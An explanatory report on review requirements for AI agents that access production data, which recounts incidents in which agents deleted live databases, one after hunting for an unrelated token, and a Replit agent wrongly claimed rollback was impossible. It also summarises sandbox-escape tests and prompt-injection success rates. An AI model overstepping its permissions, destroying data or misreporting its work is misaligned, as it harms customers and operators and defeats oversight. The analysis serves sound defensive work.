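# Should AI agents face the same review requirements as human engineers when they access production data?

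## How is an engineer's access to production data reviewed?

Production data is the live data that an online service runs on, such as customers' current accounts, orders, messages and payments. Engineers do most of their work without it, trying out changes on test data and then in staging, a copy of the system where mistakes don't affect customers. But some faults appear only in real records, so engineers sometimes have to read those records and occasionally change them. Companies commonly restrict who may do this and have a person or system other than the requester check the access before or after it happens. Review, in the broad sense, means any such check.

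AI agents now need the same access to production data as engineers. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as running commands or querying a database, with little or no step-by-step direction. Whether agents should face the same checks as engineers depends on what those checks are for, so this section first explains how engineers' access is reviewed.

A system controls access by checking a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves who is calling and what the caller may do. Programs need credentials too. A job that sends invoices every night, for example, signs in through a service account, which belongs to the program rather than to a person. Nobody types that account's password. The key is usually stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file can use the key.

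### Why companies restrict their own engineers

One reason to control access is that engineers make mistakes. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a talk by two Google engineers, describes someone who means to shut down a service in an idle group of machines but shuts down a live one because of a typo, a wrong command in the clipboard or the wrong terminal window. The talk also calculates how this risk grows with the number of people who have access. If about 14 people share the on-call rota of each service, then 100 services put 1,400 people in a position to make a serious error. If each person independently has a probability *p* of causing a major outage, the chance of at least one outage among *n* people is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.1%, that is just under 1.4% for one team and over 75% for all 1,400. The 0.1% is only an illustration, but any small risk per person grows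 in this way when enough people can each do serious damage alone. The measured benefit of tighter control was more modest. From a sample of past incident reports, the two engineers estimated that their approach could have prevented or softened about 13% of the outages it was meant to address, though the savings still exceeded the cost.

Snooping is a different problem because the engineer does it deliberately. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) against the camera company Ring alleges that before September 2017, Ring gave every employee and hundreds of contractors access to every customer's videos. An engineer working on an outdoor floodlight camera could watch footage from inside bedrooms. According to the complaint, one employee spent the summer of 2017 viewing thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women. When a colleague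 reported him, her supervisor at first replied that it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. Ring kept no record of why anyone viewed the videos, so it had little evidence to challenge that reply.

Restrictions also limit what a thief can do with a stolen account. According to the FTC's 2018 complaint, *In the Matter of Uber Technologies, Inc*, Uber let all its engineers and programs share a single key to its cloud file store until about September 2014, and the key carried full administrative rights. In May 2014 an intruder got in with a key that an Uber engineer had posted publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub, and opened a file with more than 100,000 drivers' names and licence numbers. Sharing one key also makes it hard to tell from a log which engineer or program used it. The FTC treated both companies' practices as breaches of consumer-protection law, so internal access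 is also a legal matter.

The principles behind such restrictions date from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight of them in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Two matter most for access to data. Least privilege means that every program and every user works with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", which limits the damage from an accident or an error. Separation of privilege means that a lock needs two keys, as a bank's safe-deposit box does. If different holders keep the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Two-person approval, which requires a second person's consent for a sensitive action, is the everyday form of this principle.

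Neither principle applies only to people. Least privilege explicitly covers programs, and Saltzer and Schroeder allowed that a program might hold one of the two keys. They also offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look.

### Four points at which review can happen

Suppose a customer complains that a payment failed even though the bank shows the money leaving the account. The support team cannot explain it, so they send the ticket to an engineer, who needs to see the payment's record.

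Someone may have reviewed her access long before, when she joined the team. At the software company GitLab, for example, people get access to production tools through their role or an approved request, and the company reviews the list every quarter. Access that an engineer can use at any time, whether or not she has a task that needs it, is called standing access. GitLab's site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep the service running, can open a command prompt on the live application without approval, according to the company's *Accessing the Rails Console as an SRE*. Standing access is convenient in an emergency, but whoever granted it knew nothing about this payment, and a thief who steals her credentials gets it too.

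Review can also happen when a session opens. With just-in-time access, an engineer has no rights until she requests them, and they expire after a short period. GitLab's *Database Access via Teleport* describes the steps for getting access through a tool called Teleport. The engineer names the database, chooses read-only or read-write access, and links to the issue or support ticket. An automated message goes to a chat channel, a manager approves the request, and the access expires after 12 hours. She can read most non-production databases without asking anyone.

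Under GitLab's *Teleport Approver Workflow*, managers in engineering or security may approve reads of production data, while writes need approval from an SRE or a database specialist. The approver checks that the request's link is permanent and that the ticket explains why the engineer needs access now and what she will use it for, then judges whether the requested role fits. In GitLab's *Update file Connect_to_Rails_Console_via_Teleport.md*, an employee reports that an approver refused a request because the link led to a chat message that the company would delete after 90 days. Smaller companies often have no such review. A speaker who posts as ramimacisabird writes in a slide deck that just-in-time access arrives when a company has around 500 engineers.

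The manager approves access to a database for a stated reason, but not individual queries. The approval does not limit the engineer to the one customer in the ticket, so she could look up others for the next 12 hours.

A check on each query or change closes that gap. Say she finds the payment stuck halfway and writes a command to correct it. If she forgets the clause that limits it to that payment, the command will change every row in the table. A colleague who reads the command first may notice the mistake. GitLab's *Access Requests* goes further for the live application's console, saying that when a developer wants to write as well as read, it is best for an SRE to take the commands and run them.

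*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a Google book on security, argues that approval works best for small, well-defined operations, because the approver knows precisely what she is authorising. It also warns that approvals are worth little unless people can refuse them, and an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager or a senior colleague standing over the desk.

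The last chance to review access comes afterwards, through the audit trail, which records who did what to which data, when and under whose authority. Barrett and colleagues describe a check that closely fits the payment case. When support staff open a customer's payment details, they attach the customer's case number, and a program can then confirm that the details belong to the customer who opened the case. Free-text reasons would make this check much harder to automate. A broad interactive session would too, because a log entry showing that the engineer opened a session does not show what she did in it.

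Someone also has to act on the logs. The FTC alleges that from August 2015 to May 2016, Uber was slow to follow up on automated alerts about possible misuse of personal data. For roughly the first six months of that period, it allegedly monitored access only to the accounts of executives and other prominent insiders, unless an employee reported a colleague.

Engineers sometimes need access too urgently to wait for approval, for example when every payment on the site is failing and the approval tool is also down. Break-glass access lets them skip approval in an emergency and have their access reviewed afterwards. Barrett and colleagues recommend limiting it to the team responsible for keeping the service up, monitoring every use and testing the mechanism regularly. A team might review the past week's uses at its weekly meeting. Frequent use is a warning sign, often that engineers lack a safer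 tool for some routine task.

### How Google keeps people away from production

Google has published an unusually developed version of these practices. Czapiński and Wolafka presented its rule that every change in production must come from automation, pass a software check beforehand, or go through an audited break-glass mechanism. Google (2024) calls the controls that implement this rule No Persons.

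At a company built this way, the engineer with the failed payment would send a command to a safe proxy instead of opening a database session. A safe proxy is a program that accepts only a fixed set of commands and runs them on her behalf. It runs harmless commands immediately, such as listing how much computing capacity a service is using, but holds risky ones until a second authorised person agrees. Google counts accessing data as risky, along with deleting data and shutting down a service. The proxy logs who ran each command, when and why. It can also limit the rate of requests so that nobody can copy customer records in bulk.

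If no proxy command fits the job, the engineer can request temporary membership of the group that controls the service. The request needs a business justification and another person's approval, and the membership typically lasts less than a day. For sufficiently sensitive services, the justification must cite an ongoing production emergency. For the most critical services, even emergency access needs a second person, and a security team later audits every grant. Google keeps one exception for when its own controls have locked everyone out. It stores the keys for that offline in tamper-resistant hardware and records a full transcript of any session that uses them.

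Few companies work like this. The conference talk *The Path to Zero-Touch Production* observes that engineers commonly touch production every day, even at companies with strong security programmes. The approach needs a lot of automation, and someone has to build and maintain the proxies. It is best seen as the strict end of a range, with GitLab's 12-hour grants somewhere in the middle and Ring's early practice at the other end.

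Czapiński and Wolafka conceded that automation makes mistakes too, but they preferred it to people because a team has to fix a faulty program only once, whereas people join and leave all the time and repeat one another's errors. They had in mind conventional programs, which do the same thing each time. An agent is also software, but Malesevic and Heiser, writing about Google's own agents in *AI in SRE* (2026), note that such systems are not always deterministic. A preference for automation over people therefore doesn't settle whether to treat an agent like a conventional program or like a person.

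### How an agent reaches a database

*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), a proposal from Google's security staff for controlling access by both people and agents, uses "agent" only for AI that acts on its own for a person or team inside a company. An agent's model can reach a database only through the software around it. The model produces a request that names a tool and its inputs, and the software runs the tool and returns the result as text, which the model uses to produce its next request. The agent's access therefore depends on which credentials the software can use. The software usually gets them in one of three ways.

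Many coding agents run in the engineer's own terminal, so their commands carry her credentials, as if she had typed them. If a manager has just approved 12 hours of read access for her, the agent has the same access, although the manager may not know that an agent is involved. Unless something marks the agent's commands, the database log will show only her name.

A team can instead give the agent a stored key. Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a service account or a shared key, kept in a configuration file or in the settings a program reads at startup. Okta sells identity software, so it has an interest in criticizing this arrangement, but Uber's shared key shows that the danger is older than agents. Teams tend to review a stored key only once, when someone creates it. An agent may also find a key that nobody meant it to have. Auth0 (2026)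 describes a coding agent that found such a key and deleted a company's production database.

The third route is a tool server, a program that sits between the agent and the company's systems and offers a set list of operations. Many such servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open specification that lets agents discover and call the available tools. *AI in SRE*, a longer Google paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes an MCP server that agents use to search logs, read monitoring data and start traffic shifts. Any tool on it that can alter production first goes through a separate safety check. A tool server can do for agents what a safe proxy does for engineers, and it gives a company a place to review each operation. Its protection depends on the list of tools, so a server whose only tool runs any database command restricts very little.

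### Four possible answers

The first option is for the agent to inherit its user's permissions and reviews. Once the engineer has clearance to look into the failed payment, she may do it by hand or through an agent, and nobody reviews the agent separately. Okta's *AI Identity Security Compliance Checklist* (2026) recommends limiting an agent to its user's permissions, so that even a compromised agent cannot exceed them. It also recommends human approval for sensitive operations such as deleting a database or spending more than $1,000. Valente and Zalewski warn that employees often have far more access than their current task needs, and an agent that inherits their full permissions gets all of it.

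Alternatively, the agent could go through the same access process as an engineer, but under its own identity. It would make its own request, cite the ticket and receive its own short-lived access, and the log would record its name. Malesevic and Heiser adopt this as a principle for Google's agents, which must have their own roles and permissions and meet security, safety and privacy requirements "the same way as current systems and humans". Gerstenhaber, a Google Cloud manager quoted in Computer Weekly, would give a "virtual employee" sensitive data only with identity, permissions and an audit in place, because the same applies to real employees.

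Others want stricter review for agents than for people. Papapanagiotou and colleagues would deny agents the standing credentials that their developers hold, and would add controls missing from Google's published rules for staff. Every system that an agent can act on would have to offer a dry run, which predicts an action's effect without carrying it out. Automatic cut-offs would stop an agent stuck in a loop, and some actions would remain open to humans only. A person would approve each change an agent makes at first, and the agent would earn more freedom in well-defined cases through its test results. Malesevic is an author of both Google texts, and the two positions are compatible, because a company can hold agents and engineers to one standard of safety and still find that agents need more controls to meet it.

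The remaining answer is lighter review, but only for narrow, low-risk reads. Companies already make this distinction for people. GitLab's *Project Zero Console* plans automatic approval of read-only requests, and GitLab has offered developers a read replica, a copy of the database that accepts queries but no changes, with a 15-minute limit on each query. A read on such a copy cannot delete anything or slow the live service, but it can still expose people's private information. Barrett and colleagues rate read access to highly sensitive data as high risk, the same as write access, and the Ring employee who watched 81 women did so without changing any records. There is a good case for lighter review when an agent can see only the status of the one payment in the ticket, but not when it can read the whole payments table.

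## What has gone wrong when agents could reach production systems?

Five widely reported incidents between July 2025 and April 2026 show some of the ways agents cause damage in production. Agents deleted live data or a live system at Replit, Amazon's cloud business and PocketOS, a small software company. At Meta and on Amazon's retail site, an employee acted on bad advice from an AI tool. The accounts come mostly from customers who lost data, employees who spoke anonymously, and companies that make or host the tools. These sources often agree on what happened but disagree about who was at fault.

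### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an agent. Fortune reported from his online posts that the agent deleted his project's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system.

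Lemkin had also instructed the agent in writing to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). That made him the reviewer of every change. But the agent's model received the instruction and the freeze only as text, and no software enforced them. The agent was working in the development environment, where people build and test changes, and it could reach the production database from there and run the deletion before Lemkin had seen it.

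Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote that it "should never be possible". The company's main fix was to start separating development and production databases automatically, so that the agent could no longer reach live data. Masad expected the change to "prevent this categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. Replit also improved its rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot change anything. That mode is closest to what Lemkin had asked for, because it lets a user see a proposal before any command runs.

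The agent's output stated that a rollback would not work in this case, but Lemkin recovered his data manually. The output was probably wrong, since The Stack quotes a description of the rollback feature that covers "any database changes". Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged it. A less persistent user might have given up on records that were still recoverable.

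The agent's explanation of the deletion can be as mistaken as its answer about rollback, because a model composes such explanations afterwards, in response to questions. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent generated text about having "panicked" when queries came back empty and about running commands without permission, which news stories treated as an admission. The deletion itself is undisputed, since Masad confirmed it, but its cause is much less clear because the public record consists largely of Lemkin's screenshots.

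### Kiro and the outage at Amazon's cloud business

Engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, use a coding agent called Kiro, which Amazon also sells to customers. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro change a customer-facing system in December 2025. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed.

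The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports the newspaper's finding that AWS treated its coding tool, Kiro, as an extension of the engineer running it and gave it the same permissions. It also reports that the engineers did not need a second person's approval before making the change, although AWS would normally have required it.

Amazon responded in a public post, blaming "misconfigured access controls". The AWS role involved, a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on, allowed more than Amazon had intended. A spokesperson told The Stack that it was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon argues that any developer tool, or an engineer working by hand, could have caused the same outage. It adds that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless the user has configured it otherwise. Amazon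 did not say in these statements whether this engineer had changed that setting.

Amazon also describes the damage as very small. It says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Corey Quinn, a consultant who helps companies cut their AWS bills, finds the "one of 39" figure misleading. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026), he writes that the outage took down Cost Explorer for the whole of AWS's mainland China partition. Amazon told The Decoder that the outage hit one of the two regions there.

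The two sides disagree less than the word "correcting" in the title of Amazon's post suggests. Both describe an engineer with broad access and an agent that used it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but we can't tell from the misconfigured role whether a person would have chosen to. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its post includes no figures that would allow a comparison.

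The Financial Times reported a second outage involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools. A senior AWS employee called the two outages "small but entirely foreseeable". In its post, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place, but in another part of Amazon.

After the December outage, Amazon added mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack points out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether it meant production access for an agent. If a colleague reviews only the engineer's request for access, an agent could inherit that access and nobody would look at its commands. If a colleague reviews each change, a second person would have seen the plan to delete the environment and might have refused it.

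### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its production database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On Friday 24 April 2026 (the date given in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*), the coding agent Cursor was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment. It was running Claude Opus 4.6, then the flagship model of the AI company Anthropic.

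The founder, Jer Crane, describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage unit that holds a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a token that would authorize the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete storage. The volume that the agent deleted held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

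On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Railway stored its routine backups of a volume inside the same volume, so they were lost too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. He spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

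When Crane published his account, about 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data, but it later did. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces his message of 27 April announcing the recovery. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the customer has all its data again. Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site, and according to Abdelwahab the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. The harm to PocketOS and its customers was therefore a weekend of disruption and the work of repairing their records.

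Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource, so that every one of them was "effectively root", meaning it carried unlimited rights. Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it requests:

- An account token reaches everything in a customer's account, across all its workspaces.
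- A workspace token reaches a single workspace, such as one team's.
- A project token reaches one project, and the customer can narrow it to one environment within that project.
- OAuth, a standard for letting one application act on a user's behalf, gives an outside application only the permissions that the user has granted.

PocketOS had an account token, the broadest of these. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the work needed. Crane was therefore wrong, by Railway's account, that narrower tokens did not exist, but he was right that nothing had warned him about the one he had. His complaint about operations was also partly right, because the three kinds of token differ in how much of an account they reach, and Abdelwahab mentions none that could manage domains but not delete storage.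 As with Uber's shared key, a stored credential allowed far more than its purpose required, and credential design can reduce that problem.

Another problem was that Railway delayed deletions only when someone made them through the dashboard, the web page where customers manage their systems. Railway waited 48 hours before destroying a volume deleted that way, so the customer could change her mind. A deletion sent to the API took effect at once and could not be undone. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the API, and it now delays deleting the backups as well. The delay gives people time to notice a mistake without requiring a reviewer to approve deletions in advance. It would not help if an agent had copied the rental firms' customer records somewhere they should not be.

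Crane also blames Cursor, whose documentation advertises guardrails against destructive commands and whose guidance stresses human approval for privileged operations. When he asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane presents this list as a confession, but it deserves the same caution as the explanation from Replit's agent. The rule it quotes forbids destructive commands in git, a version-control tool, so it covered a storage volume only by extension. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the API and the token system have to do the enforcing. The Replit case supports him more directly, because Lemkin's instruction covered every change. Tom's Hardware had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

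### Bad advice at Meta

In March 2026 an employee at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it, and the agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, as The Information reported from internal communications and an incident report. The employee who had asked the question followed the advice, according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*. The advice was inaccurate, and following it exposed large amounts of sensitive company and user data to engineers who weren't authorised to see it.

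The exposure lasted about two hours. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports slightly less, and ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports slightly more. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level.

The agent did not change any permissions in any of these accounts. It could read the question and post on the forum, and a person acted on its post. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent could cause a breach without any special access because a person believed what it wrote. He has a product to sell, but his observation fits the facts. Limits on the agent's credentials would have helped only if they had kept it from posting.

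Meta puts the responsibility on the employee. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* quotes a spokesperson who said that the post carried a disclaimer, that the employee's reply showed they knew they were talking to a bot, and that the agent had only answered a question. The spokesperson added that the incident would not have happened if the engineer had known better or done other checks. This is partly fair, but the spokesperson left out that the agent posted without approval, which was itself an action. Readers can also learn from a disclaimer that a machine wrote the advice, but not whether the advice is right.

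Meta says that "no user data was mishandled", and a source told The Information that there was no evidence that anyone exploited the access. Both statements are consistent with the report that unauthorised staff could see the data. Engadget adds that Meta's internal report mentioned other causes without specifying them, so outsiders cannot tell how much the advice contributed to the exposure.

### Amazon's retail site and the disputed sign-off rule

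Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents within a week in March 2026. Eva Roytburg (2026) writes in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that during one incident, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. At the time, Amazon attributed the outage to "a software code deployment".

Amazon links only one of the week's incidents to AI. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon does not say which outage this was, so there is no good reason to blame the wiki for the six-hour failure. The tool apparently needed access to nothing more sensitive than old documentation. Amazon says AI wrote none of the code involved in any of the incidents, and instead blames its systems for letting a user's error have "broader impact than it should have". The company has since updated its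 internal guidance.

The Financial Times described a larger problem. It had seen an internal document, prepared for a meeting about the outages, that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which summarises the report, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted code changes. Amazon had always reviewed code, but a requirement specifically for AI-assisted work was new.

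In its post, Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. The company also told Sasha Rogelberg (2026), for *‘Proceed with caution’*, that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon adds that the Financial Times corrected some of its first assertions, but does not list the sign-off rule among those corrected.

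Later reports suggest a partial explanation. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers working on those systems must document their changes and get two reviews before deploying them. The reset is meant to add "controlled friction" in high-impact areas, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*. Roytburg also reports that phrase from Treadwell's note about the outages. The reset covers systems based on their importance, whether or not AI helped with a change. If the reports are accurate, Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for AI while reviewing everyone's changes more strictly.

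That would not explain the email, which reportedly singles out AI-assisted changes. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, or the newspaper may have misread him. The published evidence is not enough to tell. A sign-off rule for AI-assisted code might well not have covered the wiki incident anyway, since an engineer acted on advice and no AI had written any code. Two reviewers of a change to a critical system would have had a chance to question it, whatever its origin.

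### Would the rules for engineers have helped?

Holding agents to the same review rule as engineers adds a check only where engineers need a second person's approval for an action and agents can take it without one. Some of the five incidents meet this condition and others don't, though not all are easy to classify.

The Kiro outage is the best example of a human review requirement that should have applied to an agent, if the Financial Times is right that such changes normally required a second person's approval. But Amazon says it made peer review mandatory only after the outage, which suggests that an engineer using the same role could have deleted the environment alone. In that case, the agent had the same freedom as its user, and the review rule was too weak for both.

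At PocketOS no review existed for anyone who used the API. Abdelwahab writes that Railway honoured the agent's request exactly as it would have honoured one from a person's command line or an automated job. This equal treatment did not prevent the loss of the database. The 48-hour delay covered only requests made through the dashboard, so engineers and agents alike could bypass it by using the API.

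Replit's case falls between the two. Lemkin had required the agent to show him its changes, and the agent skipped that review. But he was working on his own project, and there is no sign that anyone else had to approve his changes to the database. His rule for the agent was therefore stricter than any rule for him. It failed because it was only an instruction, with nothing to enforce it. It is unclear how much an enforced approval step would have helped, because people also approve things they should refuse.

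At Meta and on Amazon's retail site, people carried out the harmful steps, so whatever review those companies require of engineers already applied. Meta referred to "other checks", which suggests that the employee could have done more, but it did not make clear whether any check was compulsory. The agent at Meta posted its answer without getting its user's approval, but a colleague could presumably have posted the same wrong answer without asking anyone, and rules about production access would not normally cover a forum post.

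Requiring agents to pass engineers' existing reviews would clearly have added a check in at most one of these incidents, and only if the Financial Times's account of it is correct. The other incidents are better evidence for limiting what a single request can destroy, whether an engineer or an agent sends it.

### No count of uneventful sessions

Masad wrote that the Replit deletion should never be possible, and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had much the same first reaction to the deletion at PocketOS. Both companies had to change their systems because such deletions were possible. The five cases prove that agents can cause this kind of damage, but they cannot show how often it happens or whether agents cause it more often than engineers.

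Calculating how often agents damage production requires knowing how many sessions they had in which they could have done so, including those in which nothing went wrong. No public count exists. Without one, five serious incidents could mean a rate of one in every thousand sessions, which few companies would accept, or one in ten million. A fair comparison would also require incident and session counts for engineers doing similar work with similar access.

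The reported incidents are not a representative sample. Outages that involve an agent are more newsworthy than ordinary ones. Quinn notes that AWS usually answers an ordinary outage with a terse notice on its status page, whereas the suggestion that AI was involved led Amazon to publish two rebuttals in three weeks. He does not think AI coding tools are uniquely dangerous, or that Amazon's outages were unusually frequent or severe. But the public learned of the Kiro outage only about two months later, when employees talked to a newspaper, and the Meta exposure also came to light through internal documents. Other companies may have had similar incidents that nobody leaked.

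Public registers of AI incidents do not fill the gap, because they collect reports of harm. One report in the AI Incident Database, *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), comes from a blog. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has another register. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* has an AI-written summary that records "significant data loss" but leaves out the recovery. A count of such entries would measure what people had reported, sometimes before the full story was known.

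Surveys show how many respondents report incidents, but not how often the incidents happen. In research cited by ITPro from SailPoint, which sells identity software, 39% of respondents reported that agents had accessed unauthorised systems and 33% that agents had accessed inappropriate data. A company where this happened once in a year counts the same as one where it happens every day. Czapiński and Wolafka could estimate the benefit of tighter control at Google because they had the company's own incident reports. A company that logs its agents' sessions separately from its engineers' could make a similar estimate.

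## How do agents differ from engineers as users of production data?

Controlled tests can give a failure rate, unlike incident reports, because the tester counts every attempt. AI developers and outside evaluators published several such tests of agents in 2026. Some measure how readily agents use credentials unrelated to their task, and others measure how often agents mistake text in their data for instructions. There seem to be no equivalent tests of engineers, so the evidence about engineers comes from past accidents and records of staff misconduct.

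### Credentials outside the task

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Siren, a test that Anthropic now runs on new models before release. The model works on a routine task inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks it can reach. The testers deliberately weaken the sandbox and place something outside it that would help finish the task. Recent models from Anthropic's Claude family reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases. The agent at PocketOS was in much the same position as these models when it found the stray token.

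Pogorelec (2026) reports a much lower figure in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, which covers Anthropic's November 2026 results for its newest model. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The 3.1% probably measures something narrower than how often an agent reaches outside its sandbox. O'Rahilly and Kaviani make a similar distinction. They found that recent models often got out, but then acted against the intentions of the people responsible for them far less often than earlier models did.

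Most companies would use Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with added safeguards, so the Mythos 5.2 result probably carries over. The Mythos 5 result does not, since the two Mythos models differ here by more than a factor of ten despite belonging to the same family. A company that tested its agent on the previous model therefore knows little about how the agent will behave on the current one.

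In Siren, simple measures at deployment cut how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%, which would lower a rate of 25% to 1%. These measures included describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a tool for reporting weaknesses. Instructions evidently reduce how often agents overstep, but they don't guarantee compliance in any single session. Replit's agent, for example, violated Lemkin's written instruction.

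Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the AI model Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of a hacking exercise in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, ran the exercise and had left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Looking up a failed payment is a much more routine task, so this rate is a poor guide to how often agents would overstep in ordinary database work.

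Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, in everyday use, unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs from the model). The model took these actions to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. An agent may need hundreds of completions for one job. If a job took 200, and each had an independent 0.01% risk, about 2% of jobs would include an unwanted action. The real share could be much lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit and unwanted actions may cluster in a few difficult jobs.

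Engineers misuse credentials too. In *Smart AI Agents and Data Security*, Steve Jones, a database specialist who posts as way0utwest (2026), compares agents that broke into outside systems during tests to malicious or bored people who find or guess a password. He adds that developers and database administrators regularly get security settings wrong. But his comparison leaves out motive. A person who uses a stranger's key usually intends to do something wrong, whereas the agents in Siren were doing routine work and ran into an obstacle. An engineer in that position would probably ask a colleague for access. Nobody has measured how many would use the key instead, so the agents' 3.1% rate may be better or worse than the human rate.

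### Instructions in customers' text

Prompt injection happens when an agent treats text in the data it reads as an instruction. Production databases are full of text that outsiders wrote, such as delivery notes, support messages and even customers' names. Suppose the engineer asks an agent to investigate the failed payment, and the payment's record includes a note the customer typed at checkout. The agent's model receives her request and the customer's note as text in the same input. If the note contains instructions addressed to an AI model, the agent may follow them.

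Tech Times' *AI Agent Security Hits Its Reckoning* (2026) reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, argued in June 2026 that this weakness comes from the way language models read text. Developers have still reduced it a great deal. The rates below come from the developers' own reports, as described by VentureBeat, The Decoder and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). OpenAI published a score of 97.13% for its model GPT-6 Sol, and in the table we assume that this is the share of attacks the model resisted.

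| Model | Setting | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 0% in 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing | 0% in 129 scenarios | The Decoder |
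| Claude Opus 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 2.0% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol | Instructions hidden in outside content | 2.87% | Cross |

Opus 4.6 withstood every attack when coding but failed most of the time when using a graphical interface, so a model's resistance to attack depends on the setting. Querying a database is closer to coding, which is encouraging, but customers can write almost anything in a free-text field, including instructions aimed at the agent.

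Repeated attempts matter because a customer can submit as many notes as she likes. If each attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of succeeding, at least one success in 200 attempts would be almost certain. The measured rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%, which suggests that some set-ups resist attack no matter how many times it is tried, while others eventually fail. A company can't easily tell in advance which kind it has.

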